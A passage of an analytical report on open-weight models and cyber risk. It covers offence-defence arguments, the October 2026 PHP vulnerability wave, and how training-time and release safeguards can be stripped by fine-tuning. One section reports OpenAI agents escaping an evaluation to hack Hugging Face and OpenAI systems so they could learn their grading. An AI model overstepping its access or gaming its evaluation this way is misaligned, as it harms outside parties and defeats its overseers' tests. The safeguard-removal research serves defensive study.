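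Defenders can probably cope with more malware of a familiar kind by doing more of what they already do, until a small security team runs out of time to investigate the alerts. The marginal risk from this criminal is low if small models remain much worse than large ones at sustained attacks, which is the main assumption here.

Such estimates go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the marginal risk for finding flaws was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer fits the largest open models now that GLM-5.3 can help build working attacks on Firefox. The team also acknowledged that their method cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, and that it does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or the harm of withholding the model. An estimate of marginal risk is therefore not enough on its own to justify a release or rule one out.

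### How small additions accumulate

A series of releases can raise the risk a good deal even if each one adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason for caution about marginal risk. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the risk by 5% compared with the one before. The total is then

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

or 63% more risk than at the start. An analyst who compared each model only with its predecessor would have seen ten increases of 5% and might have approved them all. Comparing every release with a fixed date, such as the year before the first one, would reveal the total.

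The calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If defenders also cut the risk by 5% after each release, the two effects nearly cancel (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975), and after ten releases the risk is about 2% lower than at the start. Some releases may also add no risk, because a criminal who switches to an equally good model is no more dangerous than before. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The objection to the method still holds, because an analyst who resets the baseline with each release cannot tell a harmless series of releases from a dangerous one.

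No single developer can do much about this. If Alibaba withheld its next small model, criminals could turn to one from Meta or Mistral. Each company's release therefore makes little difference on its own, even if the combined effect of all the releases is large.

### What defenders gain

People who favour open release point first to privacy and cost. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can use it to check software or investigate an intrusion without sending patient records to another company. A small model also costs little to run once the hospital has the hardware, and staff can train it further on their own systems.

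Open models may also be more willing to do security work. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety organisation, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. GLM-5.2's compliance worries SaferAI, but a security tester with permission to attack an employer's network might be more concerned about Claude's refusals.

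Open release also benefits independent research. Dombrowski and colleagues could compare models with and without their refusals only because Meta and Alibaba had published the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. They concede that many questions, such as how a model acquired a bias, require the training data, which developers of open models often do not release.

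Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms. When many products rely on one component, a single flaw can affect them all. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened computers everywhere because so many had similar processors. A political decision can also cut off many users at once, as happened in June 2026 when a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* treats that episode as a reason to scrutinise access restrictions, which governments could use as leverage over companies.

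In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) call open source "safe, secure", and good for economic growth. But open-weight models are only partly comparable to ordinary open-source software, because programmers can read source code and repair a faulty line, while nobody can read a model's weights that way.

Companies that sell closed models have a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open-weight models. Lawfare repeats a claim from an Axios source, described as close to the Trump administration, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and the companies' warnings could be correct even if they profit from them.

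Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, makes the most direct argument that defenders benefit more than attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) notes that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He also thinks skilled attackers have less to gain, since they can already break into any organisation they want. This is plausible for skilled teams but less reassuring about beginners, who cannot yet break in so easily and are the people a small code model is most likely to help.

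Saxe does think open models can do harm. His earlier essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that fear of being logged had limited attackers' use of closed models, and that GLM-5.2 freed them from that fear. He sees no way to keep AI from attackers, so he wants defenders to get it faster, including the best closed models. Kapoor and colleagues' low risk estimate for flaw-finding similarly depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. Restrictions on closed models can protect that access or undermine it.

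### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an open model helped defend a company against closed models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. *The Defender's Window*, an essay by OpenAI co-founder Brockman, adds that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. They combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet. Brockman acknowledges that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do to real systems.

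Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated.

The intrusion shows that keeping weights private does not always protect outsiders, since OpenAI had not published the model behind these agents and they still attacked another company. It is weaker evidence of how much open weights help defenders. The Next Web gives no details of what GLM-5.2 did, so it is hard to judge whether a closed model could have done the same work. Running a model locally would at least keep a victim's security logs private.

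Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, since it employs AI specialists and has a business interest in showing that open models are useful. Running GLM-5.2 requires data-centre hardware, so a small clinic with one part-time technician could not have responded in the same way, even though the weights were free.

### Why attackers may gain more

Attackers need to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with them all. If a company's systems contain 50 serious flaws and its staff have a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it, the chance that they fix every one is

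0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

That leaves even a very diligent company with about a 39% chance that at least one flaw remains. A model that helps both sides find flaws equally well can therefore still favour the attacker.

Layered defences reduce the attacker's advantage, because a long attack on a well-monitored network gives defenders many chances to notice it. Attackers therefore have the greatest advantage over organisations with one weak barrier and no monitoring behind it.

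Money also affects the balance. In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model got further the more tokens the testers spent. Drew Breunig, cited by the programmer Willison, argues that if this continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Cheap open models reduce the cost for both sides. A large bank can outspend most criminals, but a volunteer who maintains a free program usually can't. Defenders can share the cost, though, because one review of a popular program protects everyone who uses it.

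After a flaw is found, someone still has to fix it. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the small group of volunteers and contractors who, with limited time, look after the security of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. One of them has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team decides on it, so a model that produces reports faster can lengthen the queue. OpenAI has tried to ease this burden through a programme, described in its *Patch the Planet*, in which security engineers check findings before they reach a project's maintainers and then help write the fixes.

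After the maintainers publish a fix, every user still has to install it. Defenders can get ahead by using the best closed models in the months before open ones catch up, which Brockman calls the defender's window. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead at about six months. It discusses the lead mainly as time to get warning of AI systems that might seize control, and describes misuse by people as the more troubling risk.

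A six-month delay before an open model catches up could protect most banks but few clinics, because some organisations patch much faster than others. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose large companies patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines each month. After six months, 1/64 of the machines that were vulnerable at the start, or about 1.6%, are still exposed. If small organisations take six months to patch the first half of theirs, 50% are still exposed.

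SaferAI's Papadatos told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His position applies most clearly to models like GLM-5.3 and less clearly to a small code model, because it depends on which capabilities count as dangerous.

OpenAI's view is more mixed. In August, shortly before the weights of another capable open model were due, Brockman wrote that he expected the release to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He also thought AI might eventually favour defenders, because models can learn to write safer code and to prove mathematically that a program lacks certain flaws. But those benefits apply mainly to new or rewritten software, and many organisations will run their old software for years.

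### Lambert's prediction

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticised what he saw as fearmongering about open weights. But in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he still considered an open model with Mythos's hacking ability a more nuanced case than earlier scares.

By early autumn he was more confident. He considered GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for more than a month, as capable as Mythos at hacking, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk. He said his opponents predicted that current open models would cripple computer infrastructure, and he expected them to be wrong.

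*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) later collected statements that Lambert thought had exaggerated the danger, including one from Anthropic and one from the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Anthropic wrote in April that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread to less careful people and that the "fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe". Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. A few months without a disaster count against Wiblin's claim, but they can't refute Anthropic's warning about what could happen, especially since it gave no date.

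### The October 2026 wave

A few weeks after Lambert's prediction, so many serious flaws came to light within days that some called the month "Black October". The best known were two in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, which let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the European Union's CERT-EU advised organisations to take affected systems offline, and many websites went offline before a fix was available.

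Defenders found these flaws using closed models. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security company Calif discovered the first in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI had paid for. Google's security company Wiz independently found both some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI presented this as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do, but Calif thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

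A human audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, a software developer's review of the month, Silcock (2026) explains that PHP's maintainers had more pressing concerns, could not agree on a fix, and knew of no way to use the flaw in an attack. Not knowing of an attack is now a much less safe reason to wait, because models can often turn a vague description of a weakness into a working exploit.

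Leaks then shortened the defenders' head start. The PHP project had planned to publish its fix on 22 October but released it a day earlier because news of the flaws had got out. Silcock reports that attackers were already using the flaws when the fix appeared. The PHP Foundation, in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), blamed Calif for a leaked video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock now advises assuming that an exploit is in circulation from the moment a fix is announced, if not before.

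Other flaws that month also showed how hard patching can be. GitLab, which many companies use to store and build their software, fixed a flaw that had the highest possible severity score and affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). An attacker tried to use it against Alpine Linux, a free operating system. While rebuilding their server, Alpine's staff found that updating GitLab had not been enough because the underlying flaw was in a separate component, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of them resulted from the incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

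The wave of discoveries is good evidence that strong models can expose old flaws faster than people can comfortably repair them, but it is not evidence that open models caused this. In the PHP case, closed models found the flaws, and the early publicity came from people. Attackers may have used open models to build exploits after the flaws were publicized, as Epoch AI's researchers did with published Firefox fixes, but no public evidence shows that they did.

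A larger number of known flaws does not always mean more danger, either. The flaws had been in PHP and GitLab all along, and repairing them makes the software safer for everyone who installs the fix. The harm comes mainly in the days or months before people install it. According to Silcock, some critics also think the alarm over PHP2Shell was excessive, because models tend to produce "exploits" that rely on conditions a real server would not meet.

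### Lambert's partial revision

Lambert returned to his prediction on 30 October. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and admitted he is not a security expert. He regretted not defining "fine". He now expects an expensive and difficult period in which the software industry has to change how it works, and he gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe. He still thinks finding an exploit is only one of several steps towards doing harm. In the Firefox case, for example, an attacker would also have to get people to visit a malicious web page.

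Lambert's prediction would fail only if harm rose well beyond the usual level of cybercrime and open models were responsible for a substantial part of it. Disruption was widespread in October, and the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency security teams were under strain. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert is reluctant to read much into that because the industry has a long history of thefts. Nobody has tied open models to these events, so his prediction has held so far.

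The evidence so far is a weak test of whether open release helps attackers more than defenders. GLM-5.3 has been public for only a few months, and criminals need time to build tools around a new model. Private use is also hard to detect, so some harm from open models could go unrecognised. In the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and his colleague Florian Brand discussed what would change their minds. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download only in November, so the events of October could not show what attackers would do with it.

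## Safeguards built in during training

Refusals are easy to remove from a downloaded model because its weights still contain the underlying skill. Some developers have therefore tried to limit the skill itself. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to erase the knowledge afterwards, or train the model so that later changes to its weights have less effect. The effects of leaving material out have lasted much longer than those of the alternatives, but the tests that show this concern biology and medicine. In the main trial on hacking, leaving material out lowered the model's score by less than ten percentage points.

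### Leaving dangerous material out

If a developer deletes the documents about a subject before pretraining, the model should learn little about it, and anyone modifying the model later would have to teach it the subject almost from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, small enough for a workstation. The team trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without filtering. The filtering was meant to keep the models from learning things that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, the team used the biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test. Dombrowski and colleagues used the hacking section of the same test to measure the safety gap.

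The filter worked in two stages. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subject, and a simple program searched the training data for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, were kept without further checks. A small classifier then sorted the rest by whether they were about the unwanted subject, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

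Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. To measure knowledge more accurately, the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not fall. If the hacking section has similar shortcuts, the skill scores in the safety-gap study are somewhat too high.

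The team then trained the models further on biology texts, as an attacker might. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights, each made after a batch of text) and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth of that. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, so people who adapt such a model for harmless purposes are unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

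In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. Each of the team's attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think finding good text to train on may be the greater obstacle, since the proxy test and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to produce.

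Later work suggests that developers can make filtering more precise and longer-lasting. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. This reduced medical ability as much as deleting documents did, with less damage to other skills. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text, meaning that a filtered model did roughly as well there as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering became more effective as models grew, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

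Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by pushing the model away from the unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else. Their training alternates between two adjustments:

w ← w − η∇L(permitted text)

w ← w + μ∇L(unwanted text).

The weights are w, L is the model's prediction error, ∇L is the direction that increases the error fastest, and η and μ set the size of each adjustment. The first line is ordinary training, and the second makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. At 1 billion parameters, someone modifying the model needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring it to an unfiltered model's level as they needed for a model protected by filtering alone. Training more strongly against the unwanted text also makes the model somewhat worse at permitted text, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

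In addition to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false biology, but this often raised scores on the questions they wanted the models to fail. They suspect that any text that sounded like biology helped the models guess. Filtered models could also use dangerous information when a passage in the request contained the answer. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it without a model's help.

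### Why code is a harder case

Biologists can list much of the material they want to keep out of a model's training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. Nobody could draw up a comparable list for programming. Filtering by keyword works in biology because few web pages mention several pathogens, but terms such as "payload" and "injection" also have ordinary, harmless uses in software.

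A filter that makes few mistakes can still remove mostly useful text. Suppose that 1% of a collection of code is attack material, and that a filter catches 95% of it but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter deletes about 5.9% of the collection, and only about 16% of that is attack material. The remainder would probably include many bug reports, security fixes and advice on safe programming, because these look most like attacks. A model trained on little of this material may be worse at repairing software and may write code with more security holes.

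Some malware also needs no special knowledge. The script that Code Llama agreed to write, which encrypts every file in a home directory, uses functions described in any programming manual. A developer could delete every mention of ransomware from the training data and still produce a model that can write the central part of a ransomware program. Exploits need more specialised knowledge, but much of it concerns how programs use memory, which programmers also need to understand to find ordinary bugs.

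O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked poorly on general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. Hacking seems to involve both factual knowledge of particular techniques and the ability to reason about what a program will do with unexpected input, a general skill that appears throughout a code model's training data.

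The two reassurances from the biology work are also weaker for malware. Exploits and malware are already public in large numbers, so someone modifying a model may not have to spend anything close to $200,000 on suitable text. A person who finds a description of a software flaw still has to turn it into a working program, and code models are good at that task.

Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem. They also report mixed results for filtering in other areas. It was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss and has not produced durable safeguards for some narrow scientific topics. Results are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering, or how well filters work across the internet's many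 languages.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided the best evidence on hacking so far when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 that used much more computing power in later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 80 times as many as the largest models that fit on a workstation.

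According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed during this later training that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for an intermediate phase and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It also trained a version with both left in for comparison.

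In Moonshot's test, a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. It receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

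The later training therefore added 57.2 points without the cuts and 47.7 points with them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the gain. They doubled the failure rate over three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can make more attempts. If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance of success, six attempts would raise the scores to about 99% without the cuts and 96% with them. The gap might not close this much in practice, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the released model might never solve some that the other version can.

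The effect may have been small because Moonshot started filtering too late. Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on a finished model, K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about security in its main training, and later programming practice may have taught it to use that knowledge better. Alternatively, general programming skill may carry over to hacking regardless of what the model has read about security. Moonshot's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and its filter may also have missed some material. Casper and colleagues had asked whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter had approved, and it now looks as if hacking ability can.

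This makes Kimi K3.1 Pro a limited test of filtering, since nobody removed the security material from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released, so it does not measure how much further training someone would need to recover the lost 9.5 points.

The model still seems to be good at programming after the cuts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the comparison between the two versions covers hacking, so a small loss in general programming could have gone unreported. The cuts also make the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at showing which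 ones are serious.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing a model that could hack better than every existing one, open or closed. The company says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outside testing is consistent with this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Neither model completed the hardest network.

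However, AISI also calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. Criminals who want to avoid monitoring care about the best model they can download, and Moonshot's release made the best downloadable model more capable even after the cuts. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same exploit test, compared with 81.0% for the model Moonshot released, so the cuts did not keep that level of skill from attackers.

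### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model, which makes it far cheaper than training a new one on filtered data. In a simple version, the developer continues training the model to minimise

L(useful text) − λ × L(dangerous text),

where L is again the prediction error. The first term keeps the model good at useful text. The minus sign rewards errors on dangerous text, and λ sets how strongly. If λ is too small, the knowledge survives, and if it is too large, the model also loses related skills that honest users need.

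Other methods act on the model's internal signals, the numbers it computes between reading a request and choosing a token. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, trains the model to keep these signals as they were when the text is harmless. When the text is dangerous, the model learns to turn them in a direction unrelated to the original, so that later stages of the computation can't use them.

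Before anyone altered the models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. It also made models worse at using dangerous information supplied in a request, which filtering does not do. But further training quickly undid its effect, even when the models were trained on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination remained effective when the team both retrained a model and gave it the relevant information.

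The likely reason is that most unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model gets to it. Research that O'Brien and colleagues quote calls the change a "wrapper" around abilities that further training can quickly revive. That would also explain why none of the methods in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* met all three of its requirements. Glarou and Jaggi likewise say a modifier can rapidly undo unlearning done after the main training. A low score on dangerous questions straight after unlearning is therefore very weak evidence about what the model could do once a modifier has changed it.

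For a code model, deciding what counts as dangerous is as hard in unlearning as in filtering. Unlearning also leaves less room for error, because the model has already learned attack and repair skills together. No result so far shows that a developer can durably remove a model's ability to write exploits while keeping its ability to fix the flaws those exploits use.

### Training against simulated modification

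Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for people who will change its weights. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a well-known version, TAR, in 2024. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy as a hostile modifier would, and measures how much dangerous skill comes back. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same treatment would recover less, and repeats this with many different simulated modifications. In outline, the training minimises

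U(w) + λ × the average of D(a(w)) over simulated modifications a,

where w is the original weights, U is the error on useful tasks, a(w) is the weights after a modification, and D is the dangerous skill that the modified copy shows. Ordinary safety tuning considers only how the model behaves with its weights as they are. Here the developer also tries to control how it would behave after someone changes them.

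This takes a lot of compute because every adjustment requires a small training run. If each simulated modification lasts 50 steps, one step of tamper-resistant training takes at least 50 times as much compute as an ordinary step. The developer can also simulate only a sample of the modifications people might make. Someone who actually modifies the model may train it for longer or on different material, and resistance to the simulated changes may not carry over.

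O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations that found TAR held up poorly under further training, made models less fluent, and damaged skills it was supposed to preserve. They left it out of their own experiments because it was resource-intensive and delicate. They instead used a related method that disturbs the model's internal signals during training rather than its weights, but its effect also wore off under further training on harmless text. In most published tests, safeguards of this general kind lasted between a few dozen and several hundred steps of further training.

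Such figures are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks, and a safeguard can look strong if its developers tested it only against weak ones. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and the safety organisation FAR.AI built TamperBench, a common set of tests, to make results comparable. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that they tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could get past the safeguards on all of them. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that today's defences "don’t yet appear strong enough" to guarantee that a published model stays safe.

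A result of 21 out of 21 shows how widespread the weakness is, but not how much effort each model took. It is probably better evidence about refusals in ordinary models than about tamper-resistant training, which few popular models are known to use. The separate evaluations of TAR provide more direct evidence about tamper-resistant training.

Casper and colleagues argue that no safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes difficult enough to deter people. Even this is hard to achieve with open weights, because one person can do the work once and share the modified model with everyone.

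### What a small team could afford

Filtering has the best record, but it has to happen before the main training, which is the part of the process a small team can least afford to repeat. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. For one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

Assuming a data-centre processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour, training would take about 16,000 processor-hours and cost just under $50,000. The team's full filtering run used 80 processors for a day and a half, which would add around $9,000. A university group or a small company might be able to afford that.

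But those models were not meant to compete with others of their size. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on an assumed 15 trillion tokens would take about 120 times as much computing and cost between $5 million and $6 million, not counting failed attempts. Casper and colleagues warn that a filtering mistake may be discovered only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may have to start again.

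Cheap experiments with data filtering are also less informative about hacking than about biology. Researchers can quiz a 7-billion-parameter model to see whether it knows some virology. But a model that small, with so little training, would probably fail nearly every exploit task whether or not its training data had been filtered, so comparing the two versions would show little. Only developers with large budgets can run a convincing test, and they have reason to hesitate because removing part of a code model's training data could make it worse at coding.

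Most small teams start with a finished model that has already been trained on data its developer chose. They can leave security tasks out of their own additional training at almost no cost, though Moonshot's results suggest that this only slows the growth of hacking skill. They can also afford simple unlearning, which may reduce accidental harm by ordinary users, but anyone who wants the skill back can probably recover it. Tamper-resistant training costs more and has not clearly provided more protection.

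Distillation might offer a cheaper way to get some of the benefits of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which researchers trained new models to imitate a larger one, using only filtered data. The new models had at most 500 million parameters, and the researchers tested them against no more than 500 steps of hostile training, so it is too early to rely on the method. If it worked at the size of small code models, it would suit them because developers already distill some of them, including Meta's Muse Glimmer.

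Computing power is hardly an obstacle to filtering training data for a company such as Alibaba or Meta. Larger models take more computing power to train, but running the same classifier over the same documents takes the same amount. The classifier's share of the computing was 0.83% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model and would be about 0.2% for one with 30 billion. Such a company would find it much harder to decide which security material honest programmers don't need.

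## Controls on release and distribution

Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so a developer has the most control before publishing them. It can test what an attacker could do with the model after modifying it, delay the release, or keep the weights private. After release, hosting sites can remove copies and licences can forbid some uses, but neither does much to stop a determined criminal.

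### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models used to estimate the danger of a release mainly by how often the model refused harmful requests. OpenAI objected that this tests only the version the developer publishes, so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The team assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

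The team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. For the hacking version, the team added 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model had a command line, common security tools and a web browser. The team blocked websites that contained solutions and reserved a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

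On those professional challenges, the hacking version scored three percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The score estimates the share of challenges a model solves at least once in twelve attempts. The extra training raised the hacking version's score only slightly, and the gain could be due to chance. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where every model scored zero without hints. The study implies that some attempts with hints succeeded, but the model card reports that none did.

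Removing the refusals could not improve the hacking scores, because the original model had never refused these tests. The web browser hardly helped either, and the trained model did not try to use it 74% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or stopped too early. OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the scores, and none added more than four points.

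An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would help, the team fitted a curve to its results:

percentage solved after *k* attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. On the fitted curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many might be practical on a private copy of a program, but probably not on a live network.

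OpenAI used these results to support the release. Its safety framework defines a "High" level of capability, at which a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The company had already judged o3 below that level, and the hacking version of gpt-oss did no better than o3. OpenAI also ran biology tests comparing gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of the three scored about as well as gpt-oss.

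The hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, which could not be downloaded. They are good evidence that gpt-oss was not exceptionally good at hacking by the standards of 2025, but they don't show how much it added to what criminals could already do with downloadable models.

### What a test before release can miss

OpenAI acknowledged that its training might not have brought out everything the model could do. The hacking challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. Other researchers had got better results with agent software that keeps track of progress and divides a task among several copies of a model. Such software keeps improving after a model is released, so one that failed a test in 2025 may do better with 2027 tools, even though its weights are the same.

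Attackers can also combine models. A criminal might use innocent-looking requests to get the difficult parts of a program from a strong closed model, then get the openly malicious parts from a weaker model stripped of its safety tuning. Each model could seem acceptable when tested alone. The hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied already switched between models. OpenAI said its results might understate the danger, in part because it did not test combinations of models.

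A company with more money than the attacker OpenAI considered might retrain the model for an honest purpose, make it more dangerous in the process, and publish the result. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a biology start-up and notes that OpenAI treated such cases as out of scope.

OpenAI did not put the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a consumer graphics card, through the malicious training. It concentrated on the more capable model, which is a reasonable way to find an upper limit. But the two models were closer in programming ability than their sizes suggest, scoring 60.7% and 62.4% respectively on a test of fixing real software bugs. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the larger model's results apply almost in full to small code models.

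OpenAI asked outsiders to check its method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account METR published. METR could recommend only changes that would take no more than 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the thresholds for its "High" level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to reaching them.

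Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that each developer makes this decision alone, with no shared standard. They also object that OpenAI's comparison with existing models uses a baseline that shifts as new models are released. But they point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Despite real gaps in its study, OpenAI told the public much more than its competitors did.

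### Z.ai's two-week delay

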